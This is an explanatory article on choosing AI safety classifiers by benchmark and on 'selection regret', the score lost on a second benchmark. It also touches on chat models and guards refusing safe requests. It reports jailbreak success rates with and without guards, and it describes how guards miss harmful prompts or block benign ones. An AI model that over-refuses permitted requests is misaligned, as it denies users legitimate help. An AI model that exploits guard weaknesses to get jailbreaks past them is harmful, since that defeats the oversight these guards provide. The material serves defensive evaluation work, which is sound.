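# Choosing a safety classifier by one benchmark: how much performance is lost on another

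## What is a safety classifier, and how do benchmarks rank them?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content or actions as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models run one alongside the main model, and its label determines whether a user's message reaches that model or whether the model's answer reaches the user. A classifier that is itself a language model trained for this task is called a guard model. Many guard models are free to download, and deployers often choose the one that scores highest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled examples that anyone can use to score a classifier. On a second benchmark, a different classifier may score highest. Selection regret is the number of points by which the chosen classifier trails the best one on that second benchmark.

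### Where the classifier sits

An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model processes it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison made with the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that blocking a prompt at this point also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the answer, which matters when an innocent-looking request produces something harmful. If the main model is an agent that can call tools and carry out tasks, a guard can also check what the agent is about to do. IBM's Granite Guardian models cover prompts, responses and agentic workflows, according to the company's *Granite trust, safety and security*.

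One model can do several of these jobs in a single call. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety model takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional response, and returns one safety label for the input and another for the response. It can also list the categories that the content violates. Speed matters too, because the classifier runs on every request. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) criticizes many recent guards for writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which makes them slow.

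The choice of guard can make a large difference. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested five guards, one at a time, with Tulu 2, an open chat model, on 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts. All the prompts were adversarial, meaning they used jailbreaks, the tricks people use to try to get past a model's refusals. Without a guard, 79.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded. That fell to 2.4% with the team's own WildGuard model, 12.4% with NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard-Defensive and 53.1% with Meta's Llama Guard 2. However, Tulu 2 refused 16.0% of the benign prompts with Aegis-Guard-Defensive, compared with 0.4% with WildGuard. WildGuard had some advantage in this test because the same earlier project supplied both the test prompts and the method for writing its adversarial training data.

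### From a score to a verdict

Many classifiers give each item a score, with higher scores for content that is more likely to be harmful, and use a threshold to turn the score into a label. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, because its developers recommend that value. Guard models often write the label as a word instead. Without random sampling, such a model writes whichever word has the higher probability, which amounts to using a threshold that nobody set by hand.

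A lower threshold catches more harmful items and blocks more benign ones. Qwen Guard, a model from Alibaba, shows how large both effects can be. It has three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe), and whoever deploys it has to decide whether to block the controversial items. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran it on 79,331 items and counted the controversial ones once as safe and once as unsafe. The table below scales their result to 1,000 items, with counts and false-alarm rates calculated from the precision and recall they report.

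| Per 1,000 items | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 459 | 256 |
| Harmful, let through | 88 | 291 |
| Benign, flagged | 208 | 31 |
| Benign, let through | 245 | 422 |
| Miss rate | 16% | 53% |
| False-alarm rate | 46% | 7% |
| Recall | 84% | 47% |
| Precision | 69% | 89% |
| F1 | 76% | 61% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier labels safe, 88 out of 547 in the middle column. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign items that it labels unsafe, 208 out of 453 in the same column. Together the two rates make up the operating point, and the two columns show the same model at two operating points. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 459 out of 667 in the middle column.

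F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on real chatbot prompts, it had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of those is 48, but the F1 was 20.6. HateBERT, an older model for detecting abusive language, had low precision (6.3%) and high recall (77.3%), and its F1 was 11.6.

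F1 does not count benign items that the classifier correctly lets through, and it gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, even if one is worse for the deployer. It also changes with prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, even if the classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

### What the test sets contain

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no widely agreed list of what counts as undesired content, then proposes its own. The team, who worked at OpenAI, released the test set that later papers call OpenAI Moderation. It consists of web text and model-generated text rather than requests to a chatbot. The taxonomy's five main categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Erotic writing counts as undesired even if it depicts nothing illegal,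 and "I will kill you" counts as violence, although the team concedes that the same line might be fine in a story. By contrast, the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for one of the guards in its 2026 test gives a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content.

ToxicChat comes closest to live traffic. Lin and colleagues sampled 10,166 prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Of these, 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. Perspective API first filtered out the prompts that looked clearly harmless, which cut the labelling work by about 60%, and a trial suggested that this step would miss about one toxic prompt in 48. Four of the researchers labelled the rest, using a definition of undesired content from a 2019 paper by Zampieri and colleagues. The 7.1% rate is high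 compared with the rates for particular harms that Markov and colleagues saw among OpenAI's users, where 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved threatening hate.

WildGuardTest, which Rao and colleagues published together with their model, is a synthetic set of 1,725 pairs of a prompt and a response. Some prompts are direct requests and others are rewritten as jailbreaks. The harmful pairs cover 13 subcategories under the headings of privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. A request to reproduce copyrighted text can count as harmful, so the term means something very different from toxicity in ToxicChat. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rao and colleagues call this moderate, and it means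 that annotators disagreed about some of the labels the test treats as correct.

XSTest and HarmBench were originally made for purposes other than testing classifiers. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether chat models refuse safe requests because of how they sound. It contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will do badly on it. *HarmBench* (2024) compares methods of attacking and defending language models, and its first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. All 400 of its behaviours are harmful, so a classifier tested on them alone cannot raise false alarms, and a program that flagged every input would get a perfect score. Harsh and colleagues kept 103 of the 400, and the five classifiers with the highest overall recall in their study each caught 99 to 100% of them, so the set hardly separates good classifiers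 from each other.

The remaining two sets are Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails. Aegis 2.0 is the successor to NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, which has about 11,000 manually annotated examples and follows the company's own content safety taxonomy. That taxonomy has since grown, and one current NVIDIA guard model supports 23 categories, including profanity, unauthorised advice and "Needs Caution". BeaverTails has human labels in 14 harm categories. Rao and colleagues use it to test how well guards judge responses, whereas Harsh and colleagues, who evaluate only prompts, filtered it down to 11,553 items, all unsafe. Two results reported on BeaverTails may therefore not be comparable.

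Several of these sets are old for the field, but developers still rely on them. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests its new guard on eight benchmarks, including WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, XSTest and the first version of Aegis.

### How a ranking reaches the deployer

A benchmark ranking most often appears in a developer's own paper, in a table comparing the new model with others. On prompts from WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9 for WildGuard, 87.9 for GPT-4 and 78.5 for the best of the other open models. They acknowledge that such comparisons are limited because other developers define harm differently, and a model built to another definition may score lower on WildGuardTest for that reason alone.

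Some tables use data that outsiders cannot see. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard reaches 43.6% accuracy on an internal test, slightly above the much larger gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 open guards by recall, and the same 20-billion-parameter model came 13th, missing three quarters of the unsafe items. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the model judges content against a policy that the user supplies, so two evaluators can be testing rather different things.

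Even within a single study, which classifier ranks first can depend on a choice that few readers will notice. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard ranks first on recall, at 84.0%, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety is narrowly ahead on F1, 76.1 to 75.6. Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth on recall if the "controversial" label had counted as safe instead of unsafe. For this reason, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guards, says that two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

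GuardBench, an independent ranking, avoids some of these problems. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented the benchmark in November 2024. It combines 40 safety datasets and ranks guards by F1. They considered using the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, but rejected it because they thought it gives precision too much weight and hides poor recall. The public leaderboard has six columns: English prompts, English responses, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The overall score is the plain average of the six, which readers can check by arithmetic, so prompts in languages other than English make up two thirds of it.

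In October 2025 the leaderboard listed 15 models, led by IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B at 86.38 and the older Granite Guardian 3.0 8B at 85.51. On English prompts alone, the older model was slightly ahead, 90.37 to 90.09. MD-Judge, an open guard from OpenSafetyLab, had the second-best score on English responses but ranked eleventh overall because its scores in the other four languages were around 70. A company with an English-only product would have overlooked it if it had looked only at the overall scores.

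IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced in 2025 that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which it described as a test of harmful content, hallucinated content and jailbreak attempts. The leaderboard's own description mentions only safe or unsafe prompts and responses. IBM still advertises the six places on the product page that introduces Granite Guardian 4.1, but versions 3.0 to 3.2 earned them.

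These results don't show which classifier is best in 2026. The October 2025 leaderboard didn't include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or anything released since. New results are added when developers contact Bassani and his colleague, which may partly explain why the leaderboard goes out of date. Artificial Analysis ran newer guards on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and concluded that no single one is best and that the right choice depends on how much each kind of error harms the product and how much delay is acceptable.

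Suppose a company is about to open a chatbot to the public and has no labelled data of its own yet. From a handful of guards, its candidate pool, it chooses the one with the highest F1 on WildGuardTest, its selection benchmark. Its users then send messages that look much more like those in ToxicChat, which are mostly ordinary requests with a little abuse and an occasional jailbreak. About 93% of them are harmless. ToxicChat is then the target benchmark, on which the company's choice has to be compared with the guards it rejected.

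## How is selection regret calculated?

To calculate the regret of the company that chose its guard on WildGuardTest, find the highest F1 that any guard in its pool reaches on ToxicChat, then subtract the F1 that the chosen guard reaches there. With A as the selection benchmark and B as the target benchmark:

regret from A to B = (highest score on B) − (score on B of the classifier that ranks first on A)

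Both scores in the subtraction come from B. The results on A only determine which classifier the deployer picks, so the size of that classifier's lead on A doesn't affect regret. Regret is never negative, because the chosen classifier belongs to the pool and can't score higher on B than the pool's best. It is zero when the same classifier scores highest on both benchmarks. The calculation needs scores on A and B for every classifier, so anyone working from published tables has to drop classifiers that lack either score.

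### A worked example

Three invented classifiers, P, Q and R, have these scores on three benchmarks:

| Classifier | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Q | 88 | 82 | 78 |
| R | 75 | 84 | 79 |

P ranks first on X. On Y, P has 70 points and the best classifier, R, has 84, so the regret from X to Y is 14 points. Three benchmarks give six such calculations, one for each ordered pair:

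| From | To | Chosen classifier | Its score on the target | Best score on the target | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | P | 70 | 84 (R) | 14 |
| X | Z | P | 80 | 80 (P) | 0 |
| Y | X | R | 75 | 90 (P) | 15 |
| Y | Z | R | 79 | 80 (P) | 1 |
| Z | X | P | 90 | 90 (P) | 0 |
| Z | Y | P | 70 | 84 (R) | 14 |

The six regrets add up to 44, and their mean is 7.3 points.

Selecting by Y gives a regret of only 1 point on Z, because R scores highest on Y and almost as high as P on Z. Selecting by Z gives a regret of 14 points on Y, because P scores highest on Z but lowest of the three on Y. A regret figure therefore needs to be reported with both the benchmark used for selection and the one on which the loss is measured.

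Q does not rank first on any benchmark, so nobody who chooses by a single benchmark would pick it. However, it scores only 2 points below the best classifier on each. Its worst-case regret, meaning the most it falls below the best score on any benchmark, is 2 points, compared with 14 for P and 15 for R.

Two classifiers can tie for first place on the selection benchmark. If Q had also scored 90 on X, the regret from X to Y would be 14 points if the deployer picked P and 2 points if they picked Q. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) applies the same formula to models that detect unusual sounds, and it handles ties by averaging the target scores of the tied candidates. Using that average gives the expected regret of picking one of them at random, which would be 8 points here. A fixed rule such as alphabetical order also works,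 as long as it doesn't use the target scores. A tie for first place on the target doesn't affect the regret, because the highest score stays the same.

### Simple regret in best-arm identification

The formula comes from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly tries several options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. The usual measure is cumulative regret, which adds up the losses from every trial. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied simple regret instead. After the trials, the experimenter recommends one arm, and simple regret is the best arm's average payoff minus the recommended arm's average payoff.

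They illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each wrong treatment harms a patient, so the losses during the trial matter. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the quality of the formula it ends up selling. Choosing a safety classifier is closer to the cosmetics case, because a classifier's mistakes on a benchmark harm nobody.

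Bubeck and his colleagues also considered recording only whether the recommended arm is the best one, but objected that this ignores how close the recommended arm comes to the best. In the example above, choosing R for benchmark Z is a mistake, but it loses only 1 point. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that the probability of missing the best arm gives an upper limit on simple regret. This follows because a wrong choice can lose at most the full width of the payoff scale.

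Testing every classifier on the same items and choosing the one with the highest score corresponds to a standard bandit strategy. *Pure exploration in multi-armed bandits with low rank structure using oblivious sampler* (2023) describes it as uniform allocation followed by recommending the "empirical best arm". Bubeck and colleagues showed that the expected simple regret of uniform allocation shrinks exponentially as the number of trials grows.

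That result doesn't carry over to two different benchmarks. In the bandit problem, the trials and the final evaluation draw on the same payoffs, so more trials eventually reveal the best arm. Adding test items to benchmark X would make it more certain that P leads on X, but P would still score 70 on Y. Bandit theory also defines simple regret with true averages, while benchmark scores are estimates from a limited number of items. Noise in those estimates tends to push the measured regret upwards.

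### Summarising many regrets

Researchers now use simple regret to judge methods of choosing between machine-learning models. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 43 vision-language models, which match images with text. One method tested was selection by a single benchmark, which takes the model with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and uses it for everything. The paper measured how much performance this method loses on 22 other image tasks.

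The table below compares their results for this method with the invented example. They reported the mean for ImageNet. The median and the share above 5 points are calculated from the regrets they list for each task.

| Summary | P, Q and R (6 ordered pairs) | Choosing by ImageNet (22 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Median | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximum | 15 | 49.8 |
| Share above 5 points | 50% | 50% |

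The two means are almost equal, but the losses they average are very different. The ImageNet leader was also the best model on four of the 22 targets and lost less than 1.5 points on another five. It was 49.8 points behind the best model on retinal scans. Without that task, the mean falls to 5.2.

The median is the better guide to a typical loss, and the maximum shows how badly a choice can go wrong. Adding benchmarks can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a study with 20 targets will tend to report a higher maximum than a study with five. The share of regrets above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. In the invented example, half of the regrets exceed 5 points but only one in six exceeds 14, so a study should state its threshold and preferably fix it before looking at the results.

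Averaging over all ordered pairs can also count the same failure more than once. P leads both X and Z, so its poor score on Y produces two of the three large regrets in the example. The six regrets from the three benchmarks come from only two chosen classifiers.

### Regret and rank correlation

Many comparisons of benchmarks instead report a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same classifiers. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of classifiers that the benchmarks order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If Kendall's correlation is τ, the benchmarks order a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs differently (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection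 and Multiple Regression*, 2026).

The classifiers rank P, Q, R on X and P, R, Q on Z. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is only 0.5 and Kendall's is 0.33, because one of the three pairs is ordered differently. The regret is still zero in both directions, because someone choosing by either benchmark would pick P.

Spearman's correlation between Y and Z is −0.5 whichever benchmark comes first, but the regret is 1 point in one direction and 14 in the other. The correlation also uses only ranks, so it can't distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of 20.

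Regret can also be large when the correlation is high. Suppose two benchmarks rank ten classifiers identically, except that the top two are swapped. Spearman's correlation is then 0.99. The regret is the gap between those two classifiers' scores on the target benchmark, and the correlation doesn't limit the size of that gap.

Kwon and colleagues found this kind of conflict in practice. Of the six selection methods they compared, SWAB best predicted which models would be in the top five and in what order, but it also had the highest mean regret, 7.4 points. Their own method, which chooses the model with the lowest mean regret over similar tasks, was mediocre at predicting the top five but had a mean regret of 4.7 points. When they compared pairs of methods on each task, the method with the higher Kendall correlation made the worse choice in 43% of cases.

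That percentage probably overstates how often rank correlation in general disagrees with regret. The Kendall score used here covers only the models that appear in both the predicted and the actual top five, and it is zero when there are fewer than three. A correlation over all 43 models might agree with regret more often.

A second example, from medical imaging, uses correlations over the full pool. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 23 candidate models on 14 tasks, such as outlining tumours and estimating a patient's age from a brain scan. Because training every model takes a lot of computing time, they also looked for ways to predict which would do best without doing so.

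One version of the prediction rule compares each pair of models using a statistic that depends on their architectures, while the other takes a vote among the same three statistics for every pair. On four tasks that involve outlining structures in scans, voting gave the better Spearman correlation, 0.65 against 0.56. However, its top choice averaged 1.8 Dice points below the best model, compared with 0.4 for the version without voting. Dice scores measure how well two outlines overlap. The contrast shows that a better overall order can come with a worse first choice, though there were only four tasks and two of them have problems with their reference outlines.

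Rank correlation is still the right measure when the full ranking of classifiers matters, for instance when a developer wants a short benchmark that ranks them in the same order as a long one.

### Putting regrets on a common scale

A loss of 5 points may be large on a benchmark where all the classifiers score between 80 and 86, and small on one where they range from 20 to 90. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) therefore normalise each regret by dividing it by the difference between the best and worst results in the pool. If all the results are equal, they set the normalised regret to zero.

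In the invented example, the regrets of 14 and 15 points all become 100% of the range between the best and worst classifiers on the target, because the chosen classifier is the worst of the three there. The 1-point regret from Y to Z becomes 50%, because the range on Z is only 2 points. Q looks excellent in points, but it comes last on Z, so its 2-point shortfall there is 100% of the range.

Kwon and his colleagues' results for the ImageNet leader show a similar reversal. The leader lost 13.0 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 9.1 points on DMLab, a test of judging distances in computer-generated scenes. After normalisation, the loss was 27% on MNIST and 99% on DMLab.

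One very weak candidate can make every normalised regret on a benchmark look small. Kwon and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding low outliers when they measure the range. They use the standard box-plot rule, which counts a score as a low outlier if it is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile. To test this, they halved the accuracy of the weakest model on each task. Normalised regret changed by an average of 4.6 percentage points with the full range and 1.2 with low outliers excluded. A chosen model that is itself a low outlier can have a normalised regret above 100% under this method.

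*Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Susano Pinto et al., 2020) instead divides the regret by the difference between a perfect score and the chosen model's accuracy. The result is the share of the chosen model's errors that the best model would have avoided. Treating the scores as accuracies, this is 14/30, or 47%, from X to Y and 1/21, or 5%, from Y to Z. This version doesn't depend on how bad the weakest candidates are.

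Regret in points is usually easier for a deployer to act on, because if the metric is a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, the deployer can convert it into a number of missed or wrongly blocked messages. Normalised regret is more useful for averaging over benchmarks of different difficulty.

### Regret for a shortlist

A deployer can also use the selection benchmark to shortlist k classifiers, then test those on data that resembles the target and keep the best. The regret is then the highest target score in the pool minus the highest target score in the shortlist. With k = 1, this is the ordinary formula.

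Suppose k is 2 in the invented example. The shortlist from X is P and Q. Q scores higher on Y, with 82, so the regret from X to Y falls from 14 points to 2. The regret from Y to X also falls to 2, the regret from Y to Z stays at 1, and the other three regrets are zero. The mean falls from 7.3 points to 0.8. The gain requires the second round of testing, because without it the deployer still has to choose between P and Q by their scores on X.

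Renggli and colleagues defined regret this way for people who choose a pre-trained image model to train further on their own data, and who can do this for only a few models. *SHiFT* (2022), which presents a search engine for such models, notes that a large and diverse shortlist is much more likely to give a small regret.

Tang and colleagues measured the effect on their four outlining tasks. One of their comparison methods ranks the models by their average position on five other tasks, which is close to what a deployer does with a leaderboard. Its top-ranked model scored on average 3.6 Dice points below the best model, and the best of its top three scored 1.1 points below.

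Some papers use the same name for a different calculation. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), which ranks pairs of models before someone combines them, compares the average score of the k top-ranked candidates with the average of the k best available. In the invented example, the shortlist from X averages 76 on Y, and the best possible pair, Q and R, averages 83. The shortfall is 7 points, or 8% of 83, whereas the other formula gives 2 points. An average suits someone who will use all k candidates, but a deployer who will keep only one needs the maximum.

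Results can also change with k. In one test in *To Align or Not To Align*, an existing similarity measure ranked the best pair first and did slightly better than the paper's own method for the top five. For the top 20, the existing measure's regret was 12.7%, compared with 2.1% for the paper's method.

### Comparison with a random pick

A regret of 5 points is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a classifier picked at random, whose expected regret is the best score on the target minus the average score there. In the invented example, this is 5.7 points on X, 5.3 on Y and 1.0 on Z. The mean is 4.0 points, well below the 7.3 points from choosing by a benchmark. Random choice does better here mainly because X and Y rank the three classifiers in exactly opposite orders.

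Tang and colleagues calculate the exact expected result for a random shortlist. With M candidates sorted from worst to best, the candidate in position j is the best of a random shortlist of k with probability C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of the three possible pairs in the example, one has a best score of 82 on Y and the other two have 84, so the expected best is 83.3 and the expected regret is 0.7 points. In their own data, three models picked at random had a regret of 1.8 Dice points, not far above the 1.1 points for the ranking based on other tasks.

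Nakai and colleagues show why the comparison is worth making. They tested ways to choose an image classifier that would lose little accuracy between its training images and corrupted test images. A random pick had a mean normalised regret of 39%. Choosing the classifier with the highest accuracy on clean images reduced this to 18%, but choosing the one with the lowest loss on the same images gave 44%. The uncertainty range for the 44% figure is 30% to 57%, so choosing by loss may be no worse than a random pick, but there is no sign that it is better.

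### The candidate pool and the metric

Regret depends on which classifiers are compared, as well as on the two benchmarks. Suppose a fourth classifier, S, joins P, Q and R. If S scores 89 on X and 95 on Y, P still leads X, and the regret from X to Y rises from 14 points to 25. If S scores 91 on X and 83 on Y, deployers who choose by X will pick S, and the regret falls to 1 point. A new classifier can reduce the regret only if it ranks first on the selection benchmark, and even then it may raise the regret instead.

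Adding a very weak candidate can make a selection method look better without changing its regret in points. If S scores 20 on every benchmark, the regret from X to Y is still 14 points, but normalised regret drops from 100% to 22%, and the expected regret of a random pick on Y rises from 5.3 points to 20. Choosing by X now seems much better than chance, although P is no better than before. Anyone who compares a selection method with a random pick should therefore leave out classifiers that no deployer would consider.

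The pool can also change which selection method looks best. Renggli and colleagues compared choosing by ImageNet accuracy with quickly testing each model on the user's own data. The two methods did about equally well with all 46 models in the pool, but testing on the user's data was better on almost every dataset in a pool of 16 specialised models. Nakai and his colleagues included only classifiers whose training loss was below a limit they had not fixed in advance. Some of their comparisons reversed when they removed the limit.

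The choice of metric matters for safety classifiers because they make different trade-offs between misses and false alarms. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 classifiers on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models have much higher recall than precision. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), classifiers showed the opposite pattern on social media content, where they averaged 70% precision and 48% recall.

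Suppose one guard has 95% recall and 60% precision on the target, and another has 75% recall and 90% precision. Their F1 scores are 73.5 and 81.8. Choosing the first guard gives a regret of 8.3 points in F1 and none in recall, while choosing the second gives no regret in F1 and 20 points in recall. For a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, where lower is better, regret is the chosen classifier's rate minus the lowest rate in the pool.

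Regret can also arise on a single benchmark if the deployer chooses by one metric but cares about another. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, a deployer who picked Qwen Guard for its recall would have a regret of 0.5 points if judged by F1 on the same items.

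## How large is the regret in published results, and how often?

From one group of older guards, the company that chose its guard on WildGuardTest would have picked WildGuard, which is only 1.8 F1 points behind the group's best on ToxicChat. If the company had chosen on HarmBench instead, it would have picked Llama Guard 3 and lost 18.8 points on ToxicChat.

Both figures are calculated from scores in *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) has a second set of scores, for newer guards, and most of the regrets there are zero. Neither paper calculates selection regret, so every regret in this section, and every median and share based on one, is calculated here from the papers' published scores and error rates.

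### The two sets of scores

Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They compared it with seven other guard models on prompts from six public benchmarks, and with eleven on responses from five benchmarks. They also tested the moderation tools Detoxify, Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. They give separate F1 scores for 14 English test sets, seven of prompts and seven of responses. Both work at Exstill, a company that is designing a chip to run small models such as guards. They have an interest in how the rivals score because the comparison includes Exstill's own guards.

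### Rules for the calculation

Each regret compares scores from a single paper, because benchmarks with the same name can contain different items. Choi and colleagues describe a ToxicChat test set of 2,853 prompts, while Artificial Analysis used 5,083. Within each paper, all the classifiers in a comparison were tested on the same items. Results for prompts and responses are kept separate because judging a request is a different task from judging an answer.

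F1 is the main score. When classifiers tie for first place, the regret is the average of their regrets. The published scores have one decimal place, so a regret can be off by about 0.1 points.

The pool excludes guards built by the papers' own authors, because developers choose the comparison in which their new model appears and may have adjusted the model with those benchmarks in mind. This exclusion has a large effect on one of the results below.

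The table below shows the share of regrets above 2, 5 and 10 points. These cut-offs are reporting choices and don't mark where a loss starts to matter.

| Scores | Classifiers | Ordered pairs | Median | Maximum | Above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, prompts, guard models | 7 | 30 | 6.7 | 39.1 | 67% | 57% | 40% |
| The same, with the four moderation tools | 11 | 30 | 8.6 | 93.6 | 67% | 60% | 47% |
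| Choi and colleagues, responses, guard models | 11 | 20 | 9.6 | 28.4 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| The same, with the four moderation tools | 15 | 20 | 14.1 | 74.2 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Manohararajah and Thangarasa, prompts | 4 | 42 | 0 | 4.6 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Manohararajah and Thangarasa, responses | 4 | 42 | 0 | 3.0 | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing among the older guard models by one benchmark usually lowers performance on another by several points, and often by more than 10. The same approach usually loses no F1 with the newer models, but there are far fewer of them, and one scores highest on almost every benchmark.

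### Older guards on prompts

Each row of the next table except the last shows which of the seven guard models leads a benchmark and how many F1 points that model loses on the other five. The last row gives the best score in the pool.

| Chosen by | Guard chosen | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Aegis-Guard-Permissive | – | 4.5 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 17.2 |
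| OpenAI Moderation | ShieldGemma | 5.5 | – | 13.7 | 39.1 | 9.0 | 37.3 |
| XSTest | WildGuard | 1.8 | 7.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 18.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | – | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 2.3 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 21.2 | – | 10.2 |
| WildGuardTest | WildGuard | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| *Best score* | | 72.5 | 79.2 | 94.5 | 98.9 | 81.2 | 88.7 |

Five different guards lead the six benchmarks. Someone who chooses by XSTest or WildGuardTest gets WildGuard and loses 1.9 points on average, while someone who chooses by OpenAI Moderation gets ShieldGemma and loses 20.9.

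Ten of the regrets, a third of the total, are below 2 points, and eight of those ten are below half a point. Six of the eight come from choosing WildGuard. The other two, both 0.1 points, are the loss on Aegis 2.0 from choosing by ToxicChat and the loss on OpenAI Moderation from choosing by HarmBench.

The regret for a pair of benchmarks also depends on which one is used to choose the classifier. Choosing by WildGuardTest gives a regret of 1.8 points on ToxicChat, compared with 17.2 points when the two are swapped. The difference is larger for HarmBench and OpenAI Moderation, where the regret is 0.1 points in one direction and 39.1 in the other.

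Some of the largest regrets depend on tiny leads. ShieldGemma scores highest on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, with 79.2 to Llama Guard 3's 79.1. If Llama Guard 3 had scored higher, the regret from choosing by that benchmark would have been zero on HarmBench instead of 39.1 points, and 11.7 on WildGuardTest instead of 37.3. The largest regret in the table would then be 28.4.

The scores on HarmBench are just as close. Choi and colleagues used 239 of its prompts, all harmful, so a guard's F1 depends only on how many it misses. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 98.9 corresponds to five misses and WildGuard's 98.7 to six. Choi and colleagues also publish miss rates, which don't quite match the F1 scores. WildGuard's miss rate of 1.3% corresponds to only three misses, which would put it first. A deployer who chose by miss rate would lose 1.8 points on ToxicChat, instead of the 18.8 lost by choosing by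 F1.

However, the overall result doesn't depend on HarmBench. Without it, the median regret across the remaining 20 ordered pairs is 6.4 points, and 35% of the regrets exceed 10 points.

Picking one of the seven guards at random would lose 10.5 points on average over the six benchmarks, while choosing by a single benchmark loses 9.7. The gain is small mainly because of the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. If it weren't used for selection, the average loss would be 7.5 points.

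#### Adding the moderation tools

Adding the four moderation tools to the pool makes the largest regrets much larger. Azure's tool has the highest score in the enlarged pool on OpenAI Moderation, 80.6, but scores only 5.3 on HarmBench. Choosing by OpenAI Moderation therefore gives a regret of 93.6 points on HarmBench, 57.0 on WildGuardTest and 34.9 on Aegis 2.0.

Deployers do use such tools, which is a reason to include them. But a company that wanted to catch harmful requests to a chatbot would probably notice that Azure's tool misses nearly all of HarmBench. This decision affects the median less than the maximum, with the median rising from 6.7 points to 8.6.

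#### Including the authors' own guard

Adding ExpGuard to the seven guards, by contrast, lowers the median regret from 6.7 points to 1.9, and the share of regrets above 10 points from 40% to 13%. ExpGuard has the highest score of the guard models on ToxicChat, HarmBench and Aegis 2.0, and is within 3 points of the best on the other three benchmarks. The maximum regret barely changes, because ShieldGemma still scores highest on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark and does badly on HarmBench.

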